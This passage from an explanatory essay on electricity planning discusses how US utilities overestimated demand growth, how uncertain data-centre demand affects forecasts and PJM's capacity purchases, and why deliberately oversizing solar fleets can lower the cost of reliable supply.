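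Some utilities plan this way. Carvallo and colleagues report that Idaho Power intended to deal with uncertain demand by buying small, flexible resources that it could speed up or postpone. Utah's regulator requires the utility PacifiCorp to publish "resource acquisition paths", which set out how it will respond if demand or other important conditions change. Portland General Electric planned to buy or sell electricity in the market when demand differed from its forecast. This works less well in a recession, when neighbouring utilities also have surplus electricity to sell.

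Carvallo and colleagues did not establish how much money such strategies save. The savings above depend on the example's assumptions and may not hold in a real system.

### How wrong were US utilities about demand?

Carvallo and colleagues compared the 12 utilities' forecasts from 2003 to 2007 with what happened up to 2014. All but one overestimated growth in electricity use. On average, the utilities expected it to grow by 1.6% a year, but it hardly grew. Eight of the 11 that forecast peak demand, the most power that customers use at one time, also overestimated its growth. Portland General Electric's forecasts of total electricity use over the period were 19% too high, while Puget Sound Energy's were only 1% too high.

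The 2008 recession explains much of the first error, but the utilities kept overestimating demand after it began. In 2009, the utility Avista expected the recession to end by 2011, and in 2011 it still assumed a recovery that year. It did not report that population and employment growth had begun to recover until its 2015 plan. The journal version of the study, *Long term load forecasting accuracy in electric utility integrated resource planning*, also names overestimated economic growth as a key reason for the errors.

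Utilities increasingly bought their economic forecasts from the same few companies. Seven of the 12 utilities came to use IHS Global Insight, so their errors were likely to be in the same direction rather than cancel out across the region. One anonymous planner said a supplier's county forecasts consistently overstated the recovery, and that utilities might use outside forecasts partly to deflect criticism from regulators.

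Nine of the utilities published low and high forecasts for growth in electricity use, and in seven cases actual growth fell below even the low forecast. Public Service Company of Colorado expected growth of between 1.6% and 2.0% a year, but use fell by 0.4% a year. A planner who minimised regret within that range would not have prepared for the decline that occurred.

The utilities also largely kept to their original plans as the evidence came in, even when they had the option to wait. Several had calculated that low demand would change the capacity they needed by 20% to 40%. Yet between 2007 and 2014, the 12 utilities together acquired more than 8 GW of capacity available at peak times, while peak demand grew by less than 1 GW. Retired plants account for about a third of the excess.

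Part of the surplus may have been deliberate. Carvallo and colleagues suggest that utilities may have feared a sudden rebound in demand that they could not meet in time. Building extra makes sense if a shortage costs much more than a surplus. But that safety margin belongs in the choice of capacity, where regulators can see it and question its cost. If the forecaster raises the demand forecast to be safe and the planner then adds a margin, customers pay for two margins against the same risk.

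### How much electricity will data centres need?

US utilities now face a similar problem with much larger numbers. *Power Demand Forecasts Revised Up for Third Year Running* (Wilson, Meyer and colleagues, 2025), a report from the consultancy Grid Strategies, found that the five-year forecast of growth in US peak demand had risen from 24 to 166 GW in three years. Slides from NASEO, the association of US state energy officials, attribute about 90 GW of this to data centres. Two other estimates, one based on shipments of computer chips, put data-centre growth at only 60 to 65 GW. According to Utility Dive, Wilson and colleagues concluded that utilities had probably overstated data-centre growth by roughly 25 GW.

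Even the lower estimates are far above the total growth that utilities expected three years earlier, so the old forecast may have been too low and the new one too high. EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026) expects data centres to use 9–17% of US electricity by 2030, up from 4–5% today. This uncertainty matters much less outside the US. The IEA expects data centres to cause more than half of US demand growth over the next decade but less than 10% of global growth between 2024 and 2030, according to PV Tech's *Economic and demographic trends to create opportunities for solar* (2025).

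Data centres are hard to count for much the same reason as solar projects in a grid queue. A company can ask several utilities to connect the same project, and each utility may add it to its forecast. Carvallo and colleagues had already noticed a related bias, which is that factories tell utilities when they plan to open or expand but rarely when they plan to close.

In May 2026, US grid operators lowered their summer demand forecasts because data centres and other large customers were connecting more slowly than expected (Bloomberg, *Slow Data Center Hookups Offer US Power Grids Summer Relief*, 2026). After the November elections, the analytics company Orennia estimated that 191 GW of planned data centres faced new risk (Wilden, *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments*, 2026). That is about twice the growth that utilities had forecast, which suggests that they had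 already left out many of these projects.

PJM, the grid operator for all or part of 13 US states, shows how much money depends on such a count. Its last capacity auction, in which it pays plants to be available, fell 6,831 MW short. PJM (2026) plans to fill the gap with a special purchase in 2027, with contracts of up to 15 years and an average price of at most 555 dollars per MW per day. At that price, the full shortfall would cost about 1.4 billion dollars a year. But utilities have since cut their forecasts for large customers. Howland (2026) reports in *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* that analysts at the bank Jefferies think PJM might need to buy as little as 630 MW, which would cost at most about 130 million dollars a year.

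PJM will use the option to wait by recalculating the shortfall just before it buys. It has also changed how it forecasts demand. For projects in the next few years, it expects utilities to show firm commitments, such as a signed service agreement, and it treats later projects as more uncertain (PJM, 2026). Utilities must also ask large customers whether they have made duplicate requests elsewhere, and an independent consultant is reviewing data-centre growth for the first time.

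*PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* (Howland, 2026) reports that consumer advocates and PJM's independent market monitor have asked PJM to postpone its regular December auction until it removes data centres from the forecast. They argue that going ahead could cost customers billions of dollars unnecessarily. Removing all data centres would be a mistake if PJM had no other way to supply them, since some will certainly open. A solar developer who hopes data centres will raise midday demand can weight each one by its chance of completion, as it can with rival solar projects.

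### Building surplus solar on purpose

Planners may also build surplus deliberately so that solar can supply electricity reliably. They need either enough storage to carry energy from bright days to dull ones, or enough panels to meet demand even on dull days. Supporters of the second approach call it implicit storage, because the extra panels replace part of the battery.

Suppose a town uses 100 MWh of electricity a day, and its panels produce 100 MWh on an average day. In the worst spell of the year, they produce 60 MWh a day for three days and 20 MWh on the fourth. Like the example plant, the panels must earn 32.7 euros for each MWh they can produce. Storage costs 15,000 euros a year per MWh of capacity, which is roughly the annual payment needed to recover a battery price of 150 euros per kWh over 15 years with a 6% return.

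| Panels compared with average need | Output wasted | Storage needed | Cost per MWh used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 times | none | 200 MWh | 115 euros |
| 1.5 times | 33% | 100 MWh | 90 euros |
| 1.67 times | 40% | 67 MWh | 82 euros |
| 2 times | 50% | 60 MWh | 90 euros |
| 3 times | 67% | 40 MWh | 115 euros |

The cheapest design wastes 40% of its output. Up to that point, each extra panel helps on all four dull days and saves a lot of storage, but further panels help only on the darkest day, when they produce little. The figures exclude battery losses and the storage needed every night, which all five designs share.

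In a case study of Minnesota in *Overbuilding and curtailment*, Perez and colleagues found that reliable solar power could cost the same as conventional generation or less if planners built surplus panels and curtailed part of the output. *Firm Power 2026* (2026), from the IEA's solar research programme (IEA PVPS), lists deliberate surplus among the cheapest ways to make wind and solar reliable, along with combining wind with solar, adding storage and making the rest of the system more flexible. Baptista Crespo, Amaro e Silva and Centeno Brito have applied the approach to Spain and Portugal.

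The right amount of surplus depends on the price of storage, which planners also have to forecast. In the example, surplus panels stop paying for themselves if batteries cost less than about 60 euros per kWh. Real systems have to cover longer dull periods, including whole winters, so surplus can remain worthwhile at lower battery prices. In a chart in IEA PVPS's *Firm PV Power* (2022), which assumes storage at 40 dollars per kWh, the lowest-cost system still curtails some output. Yang, Yang and colleagues, in *Implications of Future Price Trends and Interannual Resource Uncertainty*, examine how changing prices and differences between sunny and dull years affect the best combination of panels and batteries.

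Many of these studies also require solar to meet demand with complete certainty, which raises the cost. In the example, the last 67 MWh of storage is needed only for one very dark day. If an existing gas plant or a neighbouring country covered that day, the cost would fall from 82 to about 55 euros per MWh, before adding the cost of the backup.

### Why merchant owners will not build the surplus

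Most solar owners earn money only from the electricity they sell. If they have to waste 40% of their output, they need 54.5 euros for each MWh sold instead of 32.7. But the surplus pushes the price towards zero on bright days, so they are likely to receive less. On the midday price curve used throughout, merchant developers stop at about 11.8 GW, even if a larger fleet would save the system money on storage. High prices on dull days could make up the difference, but lenders rarely like projects that rely on income from a few hours a year.

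The 2022 IEA PVPS slides themselves call implicit storage "not monetizable today". Someone therefore has to pay for capacity or reliable supply rather than for each MWh, through contracts like those described earlier, where payment doesn't depend on the plant's output. A regulated utility could also build the panels and storage together and charge its customers for both.

Existing payment rules allow one limited form of surplus, the common practice of installing more panels than the inverters can handle. *Least cost firm PV power generation* compared this practice with curtailing output only when the grid does not need it, in two areas of the US Midwest. Both cost less than avoiding curtailment altogether, but the second was far cheaper. An inverter limit cuts output whenever it is very sunny, even when the grid could use the electricity.
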